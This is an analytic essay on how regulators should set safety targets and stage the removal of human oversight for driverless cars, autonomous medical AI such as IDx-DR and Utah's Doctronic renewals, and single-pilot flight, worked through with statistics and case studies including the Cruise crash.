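The third column is the most useful to a regulator, but the maker has the least reason to fill it in honestly, so someone outside the company should try to find the gaps. Waymo says its safety case includes independent analysis of its process, but the faulty school bus software still reached most of its fleet.

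The strength of a safety case also affects how much a maker can prove from the first miles on the road. A contributor to the mailing list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that Kalra and Paddock's calculation is unrealistic because it ignores what a maker knows before launch. He and his colleagues ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence a maker already has.

Suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. If the safety case had justified 90% confidence that the car was safer, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.4%. If the safety case was weak and the odds were even, the chance falls from 50% to 11%, which is still about eight times higher. The contributor adds that strong claims remain hard to prove in both cases.

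A safety case should also include a forecast that can be tested against road data. If a maker predicts 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, it should expect one in the first 50 million miles. Four would be a warning, because if the forecast were correct, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or more. Human drivers would have had ten or eleven over the same distance, so the cars would still look safer than people. But the maker would know it had misjudged something, and could look for the mistake before putting more cars on the road.

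## Setting the target for medical AI that decides without a doctor

A photograph of a diabetic patient's retina can usually wait a week for an eye doctor to read it. Designers who leave the doctor out choose to do so, usually to save money or to reach patients who would otherwise see nobody. The target should therefore require the system to do at least as well as the best care those patients could realistically get, which ranges from a specialist's examination to no examination at all.

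### The eye test authorised in 2018

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnostic decision without a doctor. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs a referral.

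Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics, none of whom had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retina's thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's result. Their grades were the reference standard, the best available account of who was ill.

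| Measure | Target fixed in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients found) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, including 37 of the 38 whose sight was under threat. The results met both targets, but the confidence interval means the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The trial was designed to rule out only a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Anyone who sets a target should say whether the measured result or the lower end of its confidence interval has to reach it.

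The figures also leave out 33 patients whose photographs were too poor for the software to analyse. Ten of them had the disease, and counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to 83%. Under the FDA's warnings, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so these ten are safe only if the clinic does so.

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the newly trained staff and partly to the more demanding reference standard. Meeting a target in the laboratory would have been a poor guide to how the test performs in a clinic.

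### Why the trial did not use doctors as the yardstick

In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the same grading scale identified. If their verdicts had been the standard, the software would have been marked wrong whenever it found disease they had missed. Many patients would also have had no doctor's verdict to use, because fewer than half of people with diabetes attend the recommended eye examinations.

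But no ophthalmologist examined the 900 patients for comparison, and the earlier studies involved different patients, so the trial does not show that the software is better than the doctors it replaces.

The comparison also covers only one disease. The reading centre noticed a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 participants. The software referred five of them for retinopathy and would have sent the other six home. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma, which an eye doctor might have noticed. The FDA warns that people with diabetes still need separate glaucoma screening, but a patient who has just had a clear result may not see why.

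### Ten thousand patients

Suppose a health service tests 10,000 people with diabetes using software with 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and 5% of them have the disease the software detects. Of the 500 patients with that disease, the software finds 435 and misses 65. Of the 9,500 without it, the software wrongly refers 9%, or 855. About a third of the 1,290 patients it refers have the disease.

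Whether 65 missed cases are acceptable depends on what would have happened without the software. The table compares the software with a hypothetical specialist who has 96% sensitivity and specificity.

| Who examines the patients | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with all 10,000 tested | 435 | 65 | 855 |
| Specialist, with all 10,000 attending | 480 | 20 | 380 |
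| Specialist, with half attending | 240 | 260 | 190 |
| Nobody | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Replacing the specialist visit with software leaves 45 more people with undetected disease if every patient would have attended. If none would have, the software finds 435 people with disease but also leads to 855 unnecessary appointments. The specialist finds more cases than the software only if more than about 91% of patients attend.

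A specialist could read the photographs remotely a day or two after the clinic takes them. Patients would then need only one visit, and the specialist would still find 480 cases. At £10 a reading, the service would pay £100,000 for 10,000 readings and find 45 more cases. That is about £2,200 for each extra case, before counting the savings from 475 fewer false alarms. If a service can afford this, the argument for using the software alone is weak.

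Better software is another alternative. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, a test the FDA cleared in 2022 achieved 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity in a study of 531 people, against targets of 82% and 87%. At that sensitivity, it would miss 35 of the 500 ill patients instead of 65. The gap is uncertain because the two trials had different patients, but a buyer today should not accept 87% sensitivity just because it was good enough in 2018.

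### Whether a referral leads to care

The 435 patients the software correctly refers still have to see an eye doctor for treatment, an appointment that half of people with diabetes already miss. The 240 patients in the third row of the table are already with a specialist when they learn they are ill. The software therefore gets more ill patients to a specialist only if at least 56% of the 435 go to their appointment.

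The randomised ACCESS trial tested this kind of software on people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the software raised the share who completed an eye examination to 100%. Wolf and colleagues, who ran the trial, found that 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal result (64%) went on to see an eye doctor. At that rate, 278 of the 435 would see one, slightly more than the 240. With only 25 patients, though, the true share could easily be below 56%.

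A target for a screening test should therefore include the share of ill patients who reach treatment within, say, three months. The clinic can improve that share without changing the software by booking the appointment before the patient leaves.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has been certified in Europe since 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reports the rest, much as in the breast-screening schemes described earlier.

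Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested AI software on the chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard. The software identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original reports. For critical findings, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. Some of the gap may come from radiologists leaving old or unimportant findings out of their reports.

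The software achieved this by being very cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have reduced radiologists' reading by less than a tenth. It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, only one of which had a critical finding. This means that one in 13 of the 130 X-rays that no radiologist would have read was abnormal.

That error rate depends on the patients as well as the software. In the Danish hospitals, 72% of the X-rays were abnormal. If only 10% were abnormal, as might happen in routine checks on healthy workers, the same software would clear 2,529 of every 10,000 X-rays, and nine of those, or one in 281, would be abnormal. A hospital should therefore measure the error rate among cleared X-rays on its own patients. It should also set a much stricter limit for critical findings.

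### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a program, made by the company Doctronic, that decides whether to renew a prescription a doctor has already written. It first asks patients about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible. State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

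The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how doctors review the software's prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists the rate at which doctors agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

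The state has since changed the first step. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. This is a clear improvement, because 250 patients across 192 drugs would have averaged little more than one patient per drug.

Later agreements do specify a rate. For Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah office requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Pilots that diagnose and treat a new problem, such as mild acne, need only 95%. But two doctors must approve each of their early prescriptions, and the software must not miss any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the prescription or refer the patient.

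Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The 91% and 97% figures would both fall short of Legion's 98%.

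The pilot was still in its first phase then. Its initial term ran to October 2026, and the state would have to make a new decision to extend it. That same month, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually operate without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

### Why agreement with doctors is a weak target

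Software can agree with doctors almost all the time and still be useless. Take the 10,000 patients again, and suppose a doctor finds 73% of the 500 ill ones and raises no false alarms. The doctor flags 365 people and misses 135. Three imaginary programs would score as follows:

| Program | Agreement with the doctor | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctor exactly | 100% | 135 |
| Is always right | 98.65% | 0 |
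| Clears everybody | 96.35% | 500 |

The perfect program scores lower than the copy because it finds the 135 patients the doctor missed. The program that clears everyone would pass a 95% target because most patients are healthy and the doctor clears them too. Likewise, if doctors approve 97% of renewal requests, software that approves every request will agree with them 97% of the time.

An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, however much harm the mistake could do. The list of medicines in Doctronic's agreement includes vitamin C and apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Wrongly renewing vitamin C will rarely hurt anyone, but wrongly renewing apixaban for someone who has started taking ibuprofen every day could lead to serious bleeding.

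The rate also depends on what the reviewers compare. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that two of the company's founders co-wrote. The software's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, but its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the software's performance better in 36.1% of them, all of which would count as failures in an agreement rate.

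Automation bias can also raise agreement if doctors see the software's recommendation first. In Doctronic's results, the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had not approved, so the second opinion could raise agreement above 91% but never lower it. A fair check would also send the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

According to a presentation by the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, so the software's agreement with these doctors could hardly be much higher. This comparison does not measure how often the doctors and the software were both wrong.

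### What to require instead

The eye trial shows a better method, which is to compare the software with the most accurate answer anyone can obtain and report missed cases separately from false alarms. Prescription renewals have no equivalent of the Wisconsin reading centre, but a regulator could combine several kinds of evidence:

- **A blind panel.** Three doctors who have the patient's full record, but not the software's decision, judge a random sample of requests. The majority's answer becomes the reference standard.
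- **Limits by severity.** The panel grades each error by the harm it could cause. The regulator might accept harmless errors in 3% of renewals but dangerous ones in no more than one in 1,000.
- **Planted cases.** Testers submit invented requests that the software ought to refuse, such as the patient taking both apixaban and ibuprofen.
- **Patients' health.** The regulator compares hospital admissions and gaps in treatment with those of similar patients whose doctors renew their prescriptions.

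Planted cases are necessary because dangerous requests are rare. If the software makes one dangerous error in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 will contain none. But if it correctly refuses 3,000 planted requests, the regulator can be 95% confident that the software would approve fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind.

Utah already does some of this. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, Doctronic grades its disagreements with doctors by medical risk, and none had exceeded "minor-to-moderate". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office had started an independent evaluation but did not yet have solid evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

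The target also needs a limit on wrongful refusals, because running out of blood pressure tablets can harm a patient too. Doctors considered 31% of the software's clinical referrals to them overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help some patients, but the adjusted software would approve cases that the earlier version had sent to a doctor, and the first 250 checks would provide little evidence about those cases. For IDx-DR, the FDA required a protocol defining how large a software change would need a new submission.

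### Should the doctor be there at all?

The best argument for removing the doctor is that many patients do not have one. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A doctor who approves hundreds of renewals a day may also add little safety, for the reasons given earlier about people who supervise reliable machines, and the review makes patients wait longer and pay more.

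In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it does not support the later ones, in which no doctor reviews the renewal before the patient gets the drug. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

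A doctor may notice problems other than the one the patient came in about. A patient who comes in about blood pressure tablets may mention a new lump, or look unwell. Doctronic's software asks about new symptoms, but it depends on patients to recognise and report them. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that systems that decide without a doctor gain speed and access but lose continual feedback from clinicians. Without that feedback, a fault that appears after an update could go unnoticed for months.

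When no doctor makes the decision, someone else has to be responsible for mistakes. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This makes sense because the maker can reduce the 65 missed cases by improving the software, while a clinic that never interprets the photographs cannot prevent them.

Utah divides the responsibility. Each renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or be able to pay claims itself. But under the Doctronic agreement, the state will not discipline doctors just for being the named prescriber on renewals they had no part in. This keeps the doctors out of the moral crumple zone, but it also means the name on the prescription is not a safeguard, and a regulator should not count it when calculating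 the rescue probability.

Liability gives a maker a reason to prevent errors only if patients find out about them. Someone who loses their sight three years after the software gave them the all-clear may never learn that the disease was visible in the photograph. The maker should therefore have to keep the images, pay independent experts to re-read a random sample of the cleared ones, and tell patients when the software has missed something.

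## Removing the human in stages and watching what follows

A clinic can test screening software on stored photographs before any patient relies on it, but some of a driverless car's faults appear only when it drives. Companies therefore start with a safety driver at the wheel, remove that person in a few places, and then expand. Each stage provides evidence for the next, but also leaves the public more exposed to the software's own failure rate, F.

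### From safety driver to empty seat

A careful company goes through five steps:

1. The car drives itself with a trained safety driver, who takes over whenever it seems about to do something dangerous.
2. Engineers count the takeovers and replay each one in a simulator to see what the car would have done.
3. Managers compare the results with criteria they wrote before seeing them.
4. The company removes the driver in a narrow operating domain, such as a few districts in dry weather.
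5. It adds streets, hours, weather and vehicles gradually, and brings the safety driver back for large changes.

The replays can greatly change the collision count. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator aboard. Waymo's cars had 18 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Simulating what would have happened without the operators' takeovers added 29, so a count of real contacts would have missed 62% of the combined total. The 29 are estimates, because engineers have to assume how everyone else on the road would have reacted.

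Waymo still goes through these stages in each new city. In July 2026, it was preparing to remove its specialists from cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with only employees as passengers at first. In Houston and Dallas, it took riders from a waiting list in February and opened to everyone in August. It also put specialists in its new Hyundai cars, even though its other vehicles had driven 270 million miles without anyone at the wheel. A different car can brake differently and have different blind spots, so the other vehicles' record only partly applies.

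### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo's safety update of September 2026 refers readers to a paper on its acceptance criteria. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve. Some cover whether engineers have finished their work, such as analysing hazards, fixing bugs and closing security holes. Others predict how the car will behave:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
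|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Simulated emergencies that others start, compared with an attentive driver, with a minimum score for each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated crashes and near-crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often and how long the car stops, slows or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or the success rate per encounter, for the most important rules |
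| High-severity situations | Whether the tests cover the situations most likely to injure someone badly, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new risks on the road and suspend all or part of the service |

Specialists report on each criterion, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board also approves the targets before each review. Waymo uses the same kind of review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

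The board also decides how to release the software, and it can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce a version gradually or cap the fleet's mileage. A cap limits the damage from a wrong forecast. Suppose the safety case predicts 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, but the true rate could be five times higher. With a cap of 5 million miles, even the higher rate would cause an average of only 0.5 serious crashes before the board's next review.

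Waymo doesn't publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. It combines the twelve results by judgement. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion formally takes priority over the others and that a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. They argue that no single measure can capture all the risk, and that industry and regulators should agree on the metrics before setting minimum values.

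That is a good reason to use several criteria, but it doesn't justify keeping the numbers private. A company under pressure to launch could overlook a missed target, and nobody outside would know. To guard against this, it could file its targets with the regulator before each review and explain every exception afterwards. Even then, the criteria would catch only what the company thought to test. Waymo had already published all twelve of its criteria when it released the software that drove past stopped school buses.

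### How Tesla and Aurora took people out

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. The employee could stop the car but not steer it, and so could intervene effectively in fewer failures than a safety driver could. Elon Musk announced rides without these monitors in January 2026, but Tesla kept them in some cars for months. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. The evidence came from an independent website that tracks the cars, according to the Chinese news report *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026).

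Removing monitors from a few cars at a time limits the risk. It would also allow a useful comparison if the company published crashes and miles separately for cars with and without monitors. Tesla instead announced a total for its unsupervised miles. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that this total rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September. Human drivers would have only about 0.2 serious crashes over a million miles, so the total is far too small to show how often Tesla's cars cause serious injuries.

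Aurora, which makes software for driverless lorries, finished its safety case before launching its driverless service. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that the company shared the case with federal and Texas agencies. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas* reports that the service started in spring 2025 on one route, between Dallas and Houston, and had covered just over 1,200 driverless miles at launch. Even if there were no crashes in that distance, the upper limit on the crash rate would be 2,500 per million miles, so the decision to launch had to rest almost entirely on other evidence.

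Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora's chief executive explains in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that the truck maker PACCAR asked for this because its vehicles contained prototype parts. He considered the observer unnecessary, citing 2.7 million tests, and said the observer would not operate the truck. By Aurora's account, the observer was not a human fallback, so the safety calculation should not include a chance that the observer would rescue the truck.

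Aurora continued to expand with these observers, and by late July 2025 it had three trucks and had begun driving at night, according to Aurora (2025). In July 2026 it launched a new generation of trucks that need nobody in the cab. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that a roadside technician may ride in the back on longer routes to fix problems such as burst tyres. The new trucks were to start on the Dallas–Houston route before moving to the rest of the network (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

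A rival, Kodiak, said in September that its safety case was 93% complete and that it would launch by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The percentage measures how much of the safety case is finished, not how safe the system is. The remaining 7% could include the claims that are hardest to prove, so a buyer should ask which claims are left.

### What to monitor after release

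Serious crashes matter most, but there are too few of them to give early warning. An operator also needs to track more frequent events:

| What to count | What a change could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes, per million miles | The safety case missed a danger | A year of normal figures can be luck |
| Near misses, per million miles | The car is leaving less room or reacting later | The software may not record the ones it failed to notice |
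| Safe stops, by place and duration | Sensors are failing, or the car is leaving its operating domain | Fewer stops may mean the car carries on when it should stop |
| Requests for help, per hour | The cars have met something unfamiliar | Fewer requests may mean the software has become overconfident |
| All of these, by software version | An update has introduced a fault | The new version may be driving on easier streets |

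Suppose a fleet expects 200 near misses a quarter and records 240. Chance alone would produce a rise that large less than 1% of the time, whereas a fleet that expects two serious crashes could not detect a 20% rise in them. But near misses are useful only if they are related to crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recordings of human drivers, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. Driving software may cause crashes for other reasons, such as failing to see a person at all, so an operator should check the measure against its own crashes.

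The operator can first install an update on 5% of its cars and compare them with the rest on the same streets at the same hours. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, those cars will cover 200,000. A new fault that appears once in 50,000 miles would then show up about four times in the first week, while the other 95% of the fleet was still running the old version.

### A trigger rule

Monitoring helps only if somebody has decided beforehand what number will make them act. Suppose the safety case predicts two serious events a quarter and six occur. If events happen independently at an average of m per quarter, the chance of exactly k is:

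P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

With m = 2, the chances of zero to five events add up to 98.3%, so chance alone gives six or more about 1.7% of the time. The table compares this trigger with others:

| Act if the quarter has | Chance if the forecast of 2 is right | Chance if the true average is 4 | Chance if the true average is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more events | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% | 71% |
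| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 11% | 39% |

A trigger of six events per quarter rarely causes a false alarm, but it would miss a doubling of the risk in about four quarters out of five. The operator should therefore investigate at four events and restrict the service at six. The forecast also has to change with mileage, since six events would be normal for a fleet three times the size.

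The 1.7% is the chance of six or more events if the forecast is right, not the chance that nothing is wrong once they have occurred. If the risk had tripled in one quarter out of ten and the forecast was right in the others, six or more events would mean a 79% chance that the risk had risen. An operator that applies a 1.7% trigger to ten independent measures every quarter has about an even chance of at least one false alarm a year. It can reduce false alarms by choosing stricter triggers for the less important measures.

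When six events occur, the operator should already have agreed with the regulator what happens next:

1. On the same day, it stops adding cars, areas and software versions, and tells the regulator.
2. Within a few days, it checks the count and the mileage, and compares the six events by software version, place, weather and time of day.
3. If they share a likely cause, it removes that cause from service. It might go back to the previous software or stop driving at night.
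4. If it finds no common cause, it cuts the fleet's mileage to a third, which brings the expected number of events back to two if the risk has tripled, or puts safety drivers back in.
5. It corrects the safety case and returns to full service only after meeting criteria it wrote before testing the remedy.

This will sometimes punish operators for bad luck, and some will object. But a false alarm reduces service for a few weeks, while waiting another quarter could mean six more serious events. One event should be enough to act on if it reveals a fault that every car shares.

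### Reporting under the UN rules

The UN rules approved in June 2026 will require makers, once the rules are in force, to monitor their vehicles after release and report how they perform, according to UN News. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), which summarizes the draft, says makers will also have to run a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, with periodic independent audits by people inside and outside the company.

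Governments are still working out what makers should report. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October to define the classes of reportable events by objective, measurable criteria. Without such criteria, a maker that counts every near miss could look more dangerous than one that counts only the worst. The Commission also wants makers to have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, such as the one that stalled robotaxis in Wuhan. A British paper raised questions about what a car should record and report after a safe stop.

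None of these rules sets a trigger like the one above. A regulator could still ask for one in the safety case, where the maker already has to explain how it will detect problems.

### Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows why regulators need to know about safe stops. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet while the department investigated.

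On the evening of 2 October, a woman was crossing Market Street against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at almost 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over out of traffic. It then moved off, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

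The car was carrying out a safe stop. Pulling over is often better than blocking a lane, but the software had not detected that a person was underneath. Engineers hired by Cruise concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on. The car had already stopped, so there was time to get help. If it had been required to stay where it was after hitting a person until a remote assistant had looked through its cameras, it would have blocked traffic for a few minutes.

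By the next morning, Cruise's staff knew about the dragging. They tried to show the full video to city, state and NHTSA officials, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. The Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it had seen ended at the first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The company later hired lawyers, who found that more than 100 employees had known of the dragging before the meetings. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

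On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and another $500,000 after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It resumed testing with safety drivers, but General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion.

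Cruise estimated that, without the recall, a similar crash could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so at that rate they would have had a 5% to 39% chance of such a crash. Unlike any crash rate, a list of everything the car might do after hitting someone, or a test with a dummy under the car, could have revealed the fault beforehand.

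The regulator suspended Cruise both for the crash and for leaving information out of its report. A regulator that relies on a company's own monitoring has to be able to trust its reports. If Cruise had been more open, the regulator could reasonably have let it keep some cars on the road while it fixed the software.

### Why airliners keep two pilots

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that some can rest. Manufacturers and airlines have been interested in letting one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the crew on some routes from three to two. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which calls this extended minimum-crew operations, considered it and decided against it for now. EASA's criterion is that such a flight must be as safe overall as one with two pilots at the controls. Better cockpit automation, help from the ground and a system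 that detects an incapacitated pilot could make up for the missing pilot.

EASA commissioned a study of letting one pilot fly while the other rests, and published its conclusions in 2025. The researchers found that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate a level of safety equivalent to having both pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off without anyone noticing. They would have no one to cross-check their actions or help with a sudden rise in workload, and a toilet break would leave the controls unattended. The resting pilot would also need time to wake up properly before they could help.

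The study did not show that such flights would crash more often. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the pilot. Nuclear regulators do the same with plant owners who want credit for an operator's actions.

By a rough calculation, they would have to prove that r is above 0.999 if a regulator applied the target that aircraft designers usually use, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for each cause. Aviation doctors have long used a rule of thumb that an airline pilot's risk of sudden incapacitation should be no more than 1% a year, or about 1.1 per million hours. At that rate, the sleeping colleague and the automation together could fail to rescue the flight only once in about 1,100 incapacitations. The autopilot gives the colleague time to wake up, unless the cabin loses pressure at the same time. At 11,000 metres, people without oxygen can think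 clearly for only about a minute.

### Landing when no pilot can

Some smaller aircraft already have a system that takes over when the pilot can't fly. Garmin's Autoland, which the US aviation regulator first certified in 2020, starts when a passenger presses a button or when the aircraft detects that the pilot isn't responding. It chooses an airport by runway length, weather and fuel, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. The system is the fallback for the pilot, who can switch it off after recovering.

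The system made its first full landing in a real emergency in December 2025, near Denver. It switched itself on after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. The two pilots had put on their oxygen masks and were able to fly, but they decided to let the system land the aircraft, and nobody was hurt.

Suppose such a system lands safely 95% of the time (an invented figure). On aircraft that already fly with one pilot, it would save 19 out of 20 flights that would otherwise almost certainly crash after the pilot collapsed, so a regulator should welcome it. But if an airline used it to justify removing the second pilot, leaving nobody else able to take over, incapacitation alone would cause about 57 crashes per billion hours. That is far above the designers' limit of one, so the system would be unacceptable as a replacement for the second pilot.
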